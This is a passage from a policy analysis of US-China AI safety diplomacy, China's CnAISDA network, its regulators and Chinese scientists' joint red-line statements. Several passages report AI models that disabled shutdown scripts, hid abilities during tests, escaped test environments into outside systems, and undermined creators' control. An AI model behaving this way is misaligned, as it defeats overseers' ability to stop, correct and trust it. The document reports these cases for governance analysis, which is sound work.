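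Japan, Australia and South Korea support Pax Silica and are also members of the Network. This overlap gives Chinese officials a reason to regard the Network as part of one bloc, even though Pax Silica has no part in testing and the three countries' testers may be neutral.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China has been more willing to discuss AI risk with the United States alone. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as preparatory, since it produced no substantive agreement.

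Two years later, in May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement contained no date, agenda or list of risks. In June a spokeswoman said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*.

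In September, the US and China clashed and reached an agreement within three weeks. On 8 September, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which is training one model on another's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known. China called the accusation "groundless". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes this dispute as one of several that threatened to derail the talks.

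Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development for safety's sake. He wrote that setting a global pace would require cooperation with China. He also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. The Chinese foreign ministry answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

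This exchange is the closest thing so far to a test of how Beijing would answer a Western call for a halt. It is an imperfect test because Amodei leads a company that competes with Chinese developers, published an argument without test results, and openly combined the slowdown with measures against China. The officials' quoted reply addressed his motives but not the danger. A Network finding without such measures would give them less to attack.

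Diplomacy continued despite the public anger. On 20 September, six days after the ministry's reply, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

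Under this mechanism, the officials who negotiate tariffs also discussed AI risk. That may help, because those officials meet often and can make deals. But it also makes it easier for either side to treat safety as something to trade. If the Chinese government received an alarming American test result this way, it would have to wonder whether the result was partly a bargaining move.

At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that the two sides recognise they are both vulnerable, not that they trust each other first. He expected agreed contacts and a shared classification of incidents to help governments establish the facts early in a crisis. Lim and Kok also cite a poor precedent from 1999, when American officials could not reach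 their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The channel could carry a warning, but nobody has published a rule for how the recipient must respond. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements leave open who would staff it, which incidents would qualify and what would follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

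### Two accounts of the same meetings

After a summit, each government publishes its own summary. The two governments' statements from September to November overlap less than the headlines implied.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "By November" | "In November" |
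| Purpose of the channel | Reporting "SI incidents" | Reporting "AI incidents" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices | Absent from the public summary |
| Human control | Bessent reports an agreement on military decisions | Xi wants AI to stay under human control in general |
| Guardrails | Trump favours at least a minimum | Absent from the Shenzhen readout |

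The White House announced that the United States and China would refer to AI as "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government published its own version a day later and used the ordinary term throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the two September texts together, and they are nearly identical apart from the vocabulary. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference in wording probably doesn't affect the scope of the talks. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on one government's description of what both agreed.

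ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against having illusions about the two countries' differences. The exchange on testing is the most promising item for anyone who hopes for a shared finding, but only the American account includes it. Chinese officials may well intend to discuss testing, though their published account commits them only to exchanging views on risks and benefits.

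Even if both sides compare methods, they may not accept each other's results. American testers might explain how they check whether a model hides its actions, and Chinese testers might adopt the technique, without either side agreeing to believe the other's report on a particular model. Comparing methods would still be useful groundwork. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could slow even those.

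Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the readout from the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump calls for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout describes no safety measure that the two leaders adopted.

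Several news reports nevertheless announced that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from Trump's interview with the American broadcaster NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi were both very interested in the subject and thought some minimum would be good, but had not discussed what it would be. The Xinhua readout doesn't contain the phrase or an equivalent. The safest reading is that the leaders had a friendly conversation about guardrails without deciding what they would be.

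A day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this very important. Such an agreement is plausible, since Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But on this subject, Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general sentence about human control.

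If a readout doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Readouts are short, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the foreign ministry's September statement as one page and light on details. Governments also omit things they have agreed to keep private. Still, neither an outside observer nor an institute that wanted to rely on a promise could hold Beijing to it if it appears only in American interviews.

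It is also unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and no report of the session had appeared by early December, although the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced it. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, the United States gave the clearest refusal to accept outside authority over AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had argued in July for shared rules and technical standards. If the two presidents meant what they said, the United States would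 currently be less willing than China to join a treaty that let an international network stop AI training. However, China gives up little by supporting global rules as long as American opposition makes them unlikely.

### Chips and suspicion

Training advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia. The United States restricts their sale to China. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which he called a second-tier product. He added that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips.

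On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new measures also cover data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power on chips they could not buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the chip restrictions among the sources of new friction, although the meeting was warm in public.

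These controls affect how Beijing would read a halt determination because both immediately reduce how much a Chinese developer trains. The United States has already shown through its export rules that it wants less Chinese training, and American officials justify this partly by the need to stay ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese reader of a Network report on loss of control would have good reason to ask whether safety was again an argument for keeping China behind.

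One reply to this suspicion is that a government already able to hold back Chinese training by restricting chips has less need to invent a danger, particularly if the resulting halt would also stop American companies. That argument does little to ease suspicion of a finding against a single Chinese model, which would add to the restrictions already in place.

Chinese officials have similarly accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported in September. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China regards America's zero-sum attitude as the main obstacle, but that he still expects cooperation on a few common interests. Relaxing the chip rules would probably do more than another joint statement to make an American safety warning credible. But the rules also serve American military and commercial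 aims, so Washington is unlikely to give them up just to make the Network more believable.

### How much official words can predict

Official statements predict Beijing's first public response better than its later conduct. If the Network announced tomorrow that all training above a certain size must stop, the foreign ministry would very probably object to small-circle governance and to rules imposed by others. It already uses this language, and it took two days to answer Amodei. The September talks are a reason not to read too much into such an objection, since the same government met to discuss AI incidents within the week.

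The doctrine presents hardly any obstacle to accepting a finding that concerns only an American model. Such a finding would not infringe China's sovereignty, and Chinese diplomats could cite it as proof that AI needs international rules. A finding against a Chinese model would be much harder to reconcile with their stated position, because foreign governments would be judging a Chinese product under a procedure China had no part in writing. A request to repeat the tests under agreed standards would be consistent with everything Beijing has published, including its call for a global testing system.

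The doctrine is less helpful on how many countries must take part. Chinese documents call for broad participation and a stronger voice for developing countries, yet Beijing has been willing to discuss AI incidents with the United States alone. Chinese officials therefore seem to object more to China's exclusion than to the exclusion of other countries. If so, Beijing might in practice accept a procedure that included China and only a few other states, even though its published principles suggest something closer to universal membership.

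Statements of principle are also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. China gives up nothing by saying that AI must remain under human control, and it would have reason to say so whether its leaders feared loss of control or only wanted to look responsible. The same sentiment appears in the Initiative of 2023 and in Xi's remarks in Shenzhen three years later, so it is not a passing slogan, but we cannot tell from this how much Chinese leaders would give up to avoid the danger. Approving the WAICO agreement and setting up an incident channel with a rival both required more of China than issuing a statement, but neither obliges it to slow any training.

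Different parts of the Chinese state also produced these texts, so any one of them is a limited guide to how China would respond. Diplomats wrote about digital sovereignty, a technical committee described AI systems that compete with people for control, and trade officials held September's AI dialogue with the United States. A Network finding would reach all of these groups, and the foreign ministry could denounce it the day it appeared while engineers elsewhere in the government began checking whether it was true.

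## China's own AI safety institute and who could order a halt in China

Even if Chinese engineers confirmed a Network finding, someone in China would still have to stop the training. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, cannot do that. The ministries that might do it have little expertise in testing advanced models, and no published law clearly lets any of them halt a training run on the grounds that an AI system might escape control.

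### A network of existing institutions

CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), chaired the meeting. He presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in dialogue with its counterparts abroad, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

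Eight institutions founded China's AI safety institute: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that cited Hinton's warning in 2024. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works on industrial policy and had done little work on AI. The founders did not include the separate safety institutes that had appeared in Beijing and Shanghai the year before.

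The institute's English name is "China AI Safety and Development Association", but DigiChina translates its Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that the word order may differ to suit domestic and foreign audiences, and that "association" may have been a way to avoid confusion with the international Network.

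CnAISDA is better described as a network. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and phone number, and its website was only in English. This fits a body meant for diplomacy rather than testing. The loose structure also meant the government didn't have to choose among rival institutions.

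*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same researchers in AI Frontiers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, has publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has official support. It is still unclear which ministry, if any, CnAISDA answers to.

At the Paris launch, the organisers circulated a proposal for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. In the English version, scientists and governments would "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold defines in advance what counts as too dangerous, and anyone deciding whether a halt is needed would have to make the same judgment. It may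 just be loose translation, but Chinese officials would presumably read the weaker version. Both versions also call for means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but neither mentions their training.

Since then, CnAISDA's activity has been mostly meetings. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, it reissued voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, was among the seventeen companies that signed the original in December 2024, but it did not sign the new version. A year later, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described CnAISDA as a network that does not evaluate models, although several of its members do. As of early December 2026, no model test under CnAISDA's own name had come to light.

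### The Shanghai workshop

On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop on testing and standards during the Shanghai conference. More than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, the Netherlands and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

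Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, opened the meeting. He named three main risks: loss of control over long tasks, misuse, and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves. He argued that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and "reproducible evaluations". Other speakers presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and a Shanghai scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The participants then discussed mutual recognition of standards and the role of AI safety institutes.

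The first four of those delegations came from countries in the Network, so CnAISDA can bring people from both sides together to discuss how to test AI. But the organisers did not name the foreign participants or say whether any worked for a safety institute. They also announced no agreement, joint test or further meeting. Recognising each other's standards would be a smaller step than recognising findings.

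Applying Yao's principle would also require action from Western governments, since Chinese testers could not reproduce a result for a closed American model without access to it. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers have argued for such access, and that people in Washington can easily see this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

### Who could stop a model

China's nearest equivalent to a licence for AI is a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under rules issued in 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The assessment deals mainly with politically sensitive content. The CAC can keep a model off the Chinese market, and the rules also let regulators suspend a service. But the rules exempt systems that a company develops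 without offering them to the public in China, so a company could finish training a dangerous model before the CAC had any reason to review it.

The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026 that list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This makes developers responsible for interrupting a misbehaving agent, which is different from giving the government power to stop the training of a new one.

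A broader law could fill the gap. A senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported plans for safety standards starting at the development stage and for legislation also covering computing power. The reports gave no timetable, and a standard for developers would not necessarily let anyone order a halt.

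The missing law would probably not stop the Party leadership from acting. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and cites news reports that officials had met major technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. A government that already discusses unreleased models with their developers could tell them to stop training. It would have to give the order to the companies themselves, rather than just close data centres in China, because Chinese developers still do much of their most advanced training on foreign chips in data centres abroad.

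Several ministries could be involved in ordering a halt. The first two columns of the table follow Asia Society's description of their roles, and the third is an inference from that description.

| Body | Main role in AI | Likely part in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Clears public AI services; regulates content and algorithms | Could refuse or suspend a service |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Could press companies to stop and set technical conditions |
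| Planning agency | Investment, data centres and economic strategy | Could withhold resources, but would also count the lost growth |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security and cybercrime | Could enforce an order |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and espionage | Could warn the leadership |
| Foreign ministry | International talks | Could receive a finding, but cannot direct the others |

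None of these bodies both specialises in assessing the risks of advanced AI and has authority over the whole field. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington too, where CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release, so the gap doesn't show that China is unusually indifferent to safety. With no such body, a general halt in China would almost certainly need a decision above the ministries, because it would affect economic growth, the armed forces and relations with the United States.

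### Chinese tests and the new benchmark

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the Chinese institution best equipped to check a Network finding. It trains large models, so its researchers know how to examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance focuses more on deciding which dangers need testing, including catastrophic ones.

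But the laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might have to judge. In his section on safety testing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affected a regulator's decision. If a company refused access to a closed model, the laboratory would need a ministry to intervene before it could begin testing.

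The industry ministry has started to build a national AI safety benchmark. On 13 July 2026 one of its research centres, which is not a member of CnAISDA, invited companies and experts to help. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the six qualities the benchmark will measure: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark is to cover 31 specific risks and combine automated stress tests with human oversight to look for false answers, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards.

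A common benchmark would let Chinese laboratories compare results and give regulators a standard to cite. It is less clear that the benchmark would help with a warning about loss of control, which is not one of the six headings. Tests of value alignment might check whether a model resists shutdown, but they might equally check whether its answers suit official values. The stated purpose is to help industry comply with rules, and the announcement gave the research centre no power to stop a company whose model scored badly.

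### How a warning would reach the leadership

If the Network reported that a new, closed model from a Chinese company hides its actions from monitors, the scientific route would begin at CnAISDA, whose stated job is to deal with foreign institutes. Tsinghua could call CnAISDA's members together, and the Shanghai laboratory could ask the company for access and try to repeat the result. If the result held up, Xue could take it to the State Council. Yao's standing would help Xue get a hearing, since Xi once praised Yao's work in a public letter. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees both economic planning and science policy there, so he would hear the arguments for and against a halt.

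The first link, between the Network and Chinese scientists, is weak. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy, one of CnAISDA's founders, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. According to AI Frontiers, the listing will probably discourage contact, even though it doesn't forbid ordinary conversation. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Chinese scientists might therefore learn of the Network's report through the news, without the details they would need to repeat the tests.

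Even if the scientists agreed, no published procedure would require a ministry to respond to CnAISDA. The industry ministry could reply that the model had passed the ministry's own benchmark, and the planning agency could ask what a halt would cost.

The security route would probably be faster. The CAC answers to a Party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC and related agencies to move quickly up this chain, so a warning could reach Xi without passing through CnAISDA.

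A finding that an AI model is dangerous might be interpreted differently by the time it reached the officials who could order a halt. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he described AI as a strategic battleground and warned of "hostile forces" using it to spread rumours and harmful information. That month he also wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Officials with these concerns would readily believe that an American model was dangerous. But they might conclude that China needed better defences and stronger models of its own, while a general halt would require China to stop developing stronger models.

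The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the problem because it means both "safety" and "security". Alvin Wang Graylin, who also co-wrote the conference report, heard from people close to the regulators that in practice regulators use it to mean security and control of information. He expects proposals based on loss of control to make little progress. Triolo attended the same conference and thought official attitudes were starting to change, partly because Xi had spoken about safety there. Both relied on conversations and speeches, so neither could show how officials would treat an actual warning.

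A document published two months later gives Triolo some support. On 14 September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts after users told them to stop, and that others hid their abilities when they noticed a test. It also cites models that broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test.

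The second version had treated loss of control as a future problem. TC260 now tells Chinese developers that existing models have shown some of the warning signs, and that these behaviours make it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. Some of the reports of these behaviours probably came from Western testers, in which case a Chinese standards body has already used foreign findings as evidence. But TC260 did not name its sources or conclude that anyone should stop training.

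As far as the public record shows, CnAISDA was also not involved in drafting the framework. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the CAC. The list is incomplete, so CnAISDA's members may have contributed, but the CAC evidently has its own experts to consult.

The framework also shows that China still lacks much of what it needs to respond to a warning. In April 2025 the Party's Politburo called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and seventeen months later TC260 was still urging China to build them. TC260 also made AI innovation and development the first priority, although it wanted timely action against risks to human survival. An official could find support in the framework for stopping a dangerous model, but no instructions on who should do it.

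### Partner or diplomatic front

Triolo views CnAISDA more favourably. He thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking for a single Chinese AI safety institute, because Beijing often divides work on strategic technologies among overlapping bodies. Canada and France also built their safety institutes from existing organisations, and both belong to the Network. If he is right, a foreign institute could talk to CnAISDA about standards while CnAISDA's members did the testing.

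The case for scepticism about CnAISDA starts with its lack of staff, budget and tests. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called it "fundamentally different" from the British and American institutes and suggested that the Chinese government had not decided how to approach AI safety. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions. They also thought the experts were genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, so the government and the experts may want CnAISDA for different reasons.

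CnAISDA's lack of legal authority is a poor reason to dismiss it, since CAISI has none over model releases either. They differ more clearly in their access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. CnAISDA seems to be on good terms with Chinese developers, but Asia Society found no comparable involvement of testers in the developers' work. For now, CnAISDA looks useful for reaching influential scientists but weak as a partner for making findings. It would become much more credible if it published test results showing that a leading Chinese model was dangerous, because a body that existed only for diplomacy would have little reason to embarrass a Chinese company.

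Now that WAICO exists, Beijing may conduct its safety diplomacy there instead of through CnAISDA. TC260's new framework somewhat supports this idea, since WAICO is the only organisation it names in its principle on international cooperation. WAICO also has a treaty, a headquarters and Xi's personal attention, none of which CnAISDA can match.

But WAICO and CnAISDA have different jobs. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to use WAICO to train people in developing countries and to coordinate positions before UN debates. WAICO's members are governments, and the United States and Britain have not joined, so it gives Chinese scientists no direct way to compare tests with CAISI or the British institute. CnAISDA held its Shanghai workshop two days after the WAICO agreement was signed, which would be odd timing if China were phasing CnAISDA out. WAICO may well take political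 attention away from CnAISDA. But if WAICO ever began to set testing standards, it would need technical experts, and China would probably find many of them among CnAISDA's members.

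## Chinese scientists in international dialogues, reports and surveys

Several of the scientists behind CnAISDA had been signing joint statements with Western colleagues for more than a year before it was founded. The statements went further than the Chinese government's policy texts. The scientists asked governments to shut down AI systems that cross agreed red lines, and called for an international check on whether each country's rules were strict enough. But they left decisions about particular models to national authorities, so China could adopt everything its scientists have signed and still reject a halt determination from the Network.

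### Five joint statements

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The counts below come from the signatory lists IDAIS published for the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Among them |
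|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, England, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng Yi; the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 24 | Yao; Xue Lan; former vice foreign minister Fu Ying; the head of Zhipu AI; ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 of 31 | Yao; Xue; Fu; Zhipu AI's chief scientist; researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Yao; Xue; Fu; a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun; two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

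At Ditchley the scientists recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their models would not cross the lines. The scientists did not say what the lines were, and they apparently had national regulators in mind.

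CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The Chinese text is slightly stronger on this point because it requires developers to obtain regulators' approval. The four founders differed in tone in the press release. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems", while Yao and Zhang spoke of global cooperation and investment in research.

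In Beijing five months later, the scientists named five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

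A model that hides its actions from monitors could well cross the last of these lines. The signatories also put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their models would not cross the lines. A model that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous would therefore fail this requirement, although it falls into a gap in the proposed treaty.

Under the enforcement plan in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each country would first register its large models and training runs. An international audit would then check whether the country's regulations met global standards, and access to world markets would depend on the result. The audit would assess China's rules, leaving Chinese regulators to assess Chinese models. If China failed, its companies could lose foreign customers, but nobody abroad could order them to stop training.

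The Venice meeting came closest to the proposed treaty. Its signatories wanted each state to set up an authority for AI risks, and they wanted an international body to bring these authorities together. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). Later it could set standards for checking that states enforced their own safety rules, with penalties such as loss of market access.

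The Venice signatories suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case "prior to further training or deployment" of models above an early-warning threshold. Each state would still decide whether to have such a rule and, presumably, whose approval counted. The signatories also asked states to work towards recognising one another's safety frameworks, and called for research into ways of checking one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories included an adviser to China's cabinet and Kwok-Yan Lam, who was executive director of Singapore's AI safety institute, a member of the Network.

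At the Shanghai meeting, the scientists stated that some existing AI systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI pointed out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The scientists again proposed an international body, this time to coordinate standards and verification for red lines. Two of the signatories were from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank. If the Network reported that a model was evading control, these two could still dispute the particular test, but they could hardly deny that some AI systems behave this way.

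Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again at the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of discussion about attacks that use AI. The resulting statement deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and treats loss of control as one of the broader risks ahead. The scientists expected small groups to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. A company could continue training during the delay.

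In London the scientists also recommended that the leading AI countries each build "domestic capacity" to evaluate models. The Chinese text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), uses the word *zizhu*, which suggests a capacity under the country's own control. Chinese officials often use it when they call for technological independence. The signatories wanted countries to share information about threats, but the statement contains nothing like Venice's mutual recognition. The omission may only reflect the subject, since governments are secretive about cyberattack methods.

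The scientists recommended release delays, which they thought especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so delays would hurt them considerably. Yao's and Zhang's support for this recommendation is therefore more informative than another general warning would have been.

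None of the five meetings called for an international body that could order a particular training run to stop. The Venice signatories wanted an international regime that would, in the longer term, prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models, but they did not say who would decide which models were that dangerous. The Chinese signatories favour domestic action on evidence of danger. They would also accept some international obligations, mainly concerning the quality of a country's safety rules and whether it enforced them.

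### Reports with Chinese contributors

The International AI Safety Report resembles a scientific finding more than the IDAIS statements do. It summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, and leaves out judgments about how much risk is acceptable. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit, Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat is in the British government.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as contributors alongside academics and other independent experts. It lists Zeng Yi later, among people from governments and international bodies, such as Amandeep Gill of the United Nations. This placement suggests that the Chinese government nominated Zeng, but does not prove it. If the government did, it has knowingly taken part in a joint assessment that British officials help to run. Yao's and Zhang's contributions show only that Beijing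 did not stop two prominent scientists from helping.

China Daily covered the 2026 edition and quoted its lead writer, Stephen Clare, on the aim of building "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI. At least one state-owned newspaper was therefore willing to present the report as a common scientific effort, which fits the first degree of acceptance, not disputing a finding, and perhaps the second, using it as evidence. But the report's conclusions don't oblige any company to stop training, so we can't infer from Zeng's participation or the coverage how Beijing would treat a conclusion that did.

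In Singapore, Chinese scientists have worked directly with a member of the Network. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a chapter on risk assessment, which covers how to measure AI risk, test for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and assess loss of control. The Network would need these methods to make a halt determination.

A second edition followed a conference in May 2026. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee come from Chinese organisations, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). They are Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All contributors took part as individuals, so none of the five represented a government.

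Zhou's role could matter most in practice because his laboratory might have to check a Network finding. A scientist who helped choose the research questions would find it harder to dismiss the resulting tests as a Western invention. The Singapore Consensus makes it easier for Chinese scientists to use Network results as evidence, but it gives them no reason to accept the Network's view of how much risk is too much.

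### Unofficial talks with Americans

Some US-China "track II" dialogues on AI, in which participants do not represent their governments, began before ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue, on AI and national security, and discusses both countries' concern about cyberattacks and biological risks that AI makes worse.

Biosecurity talks also led the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association to publish the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026. It called for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

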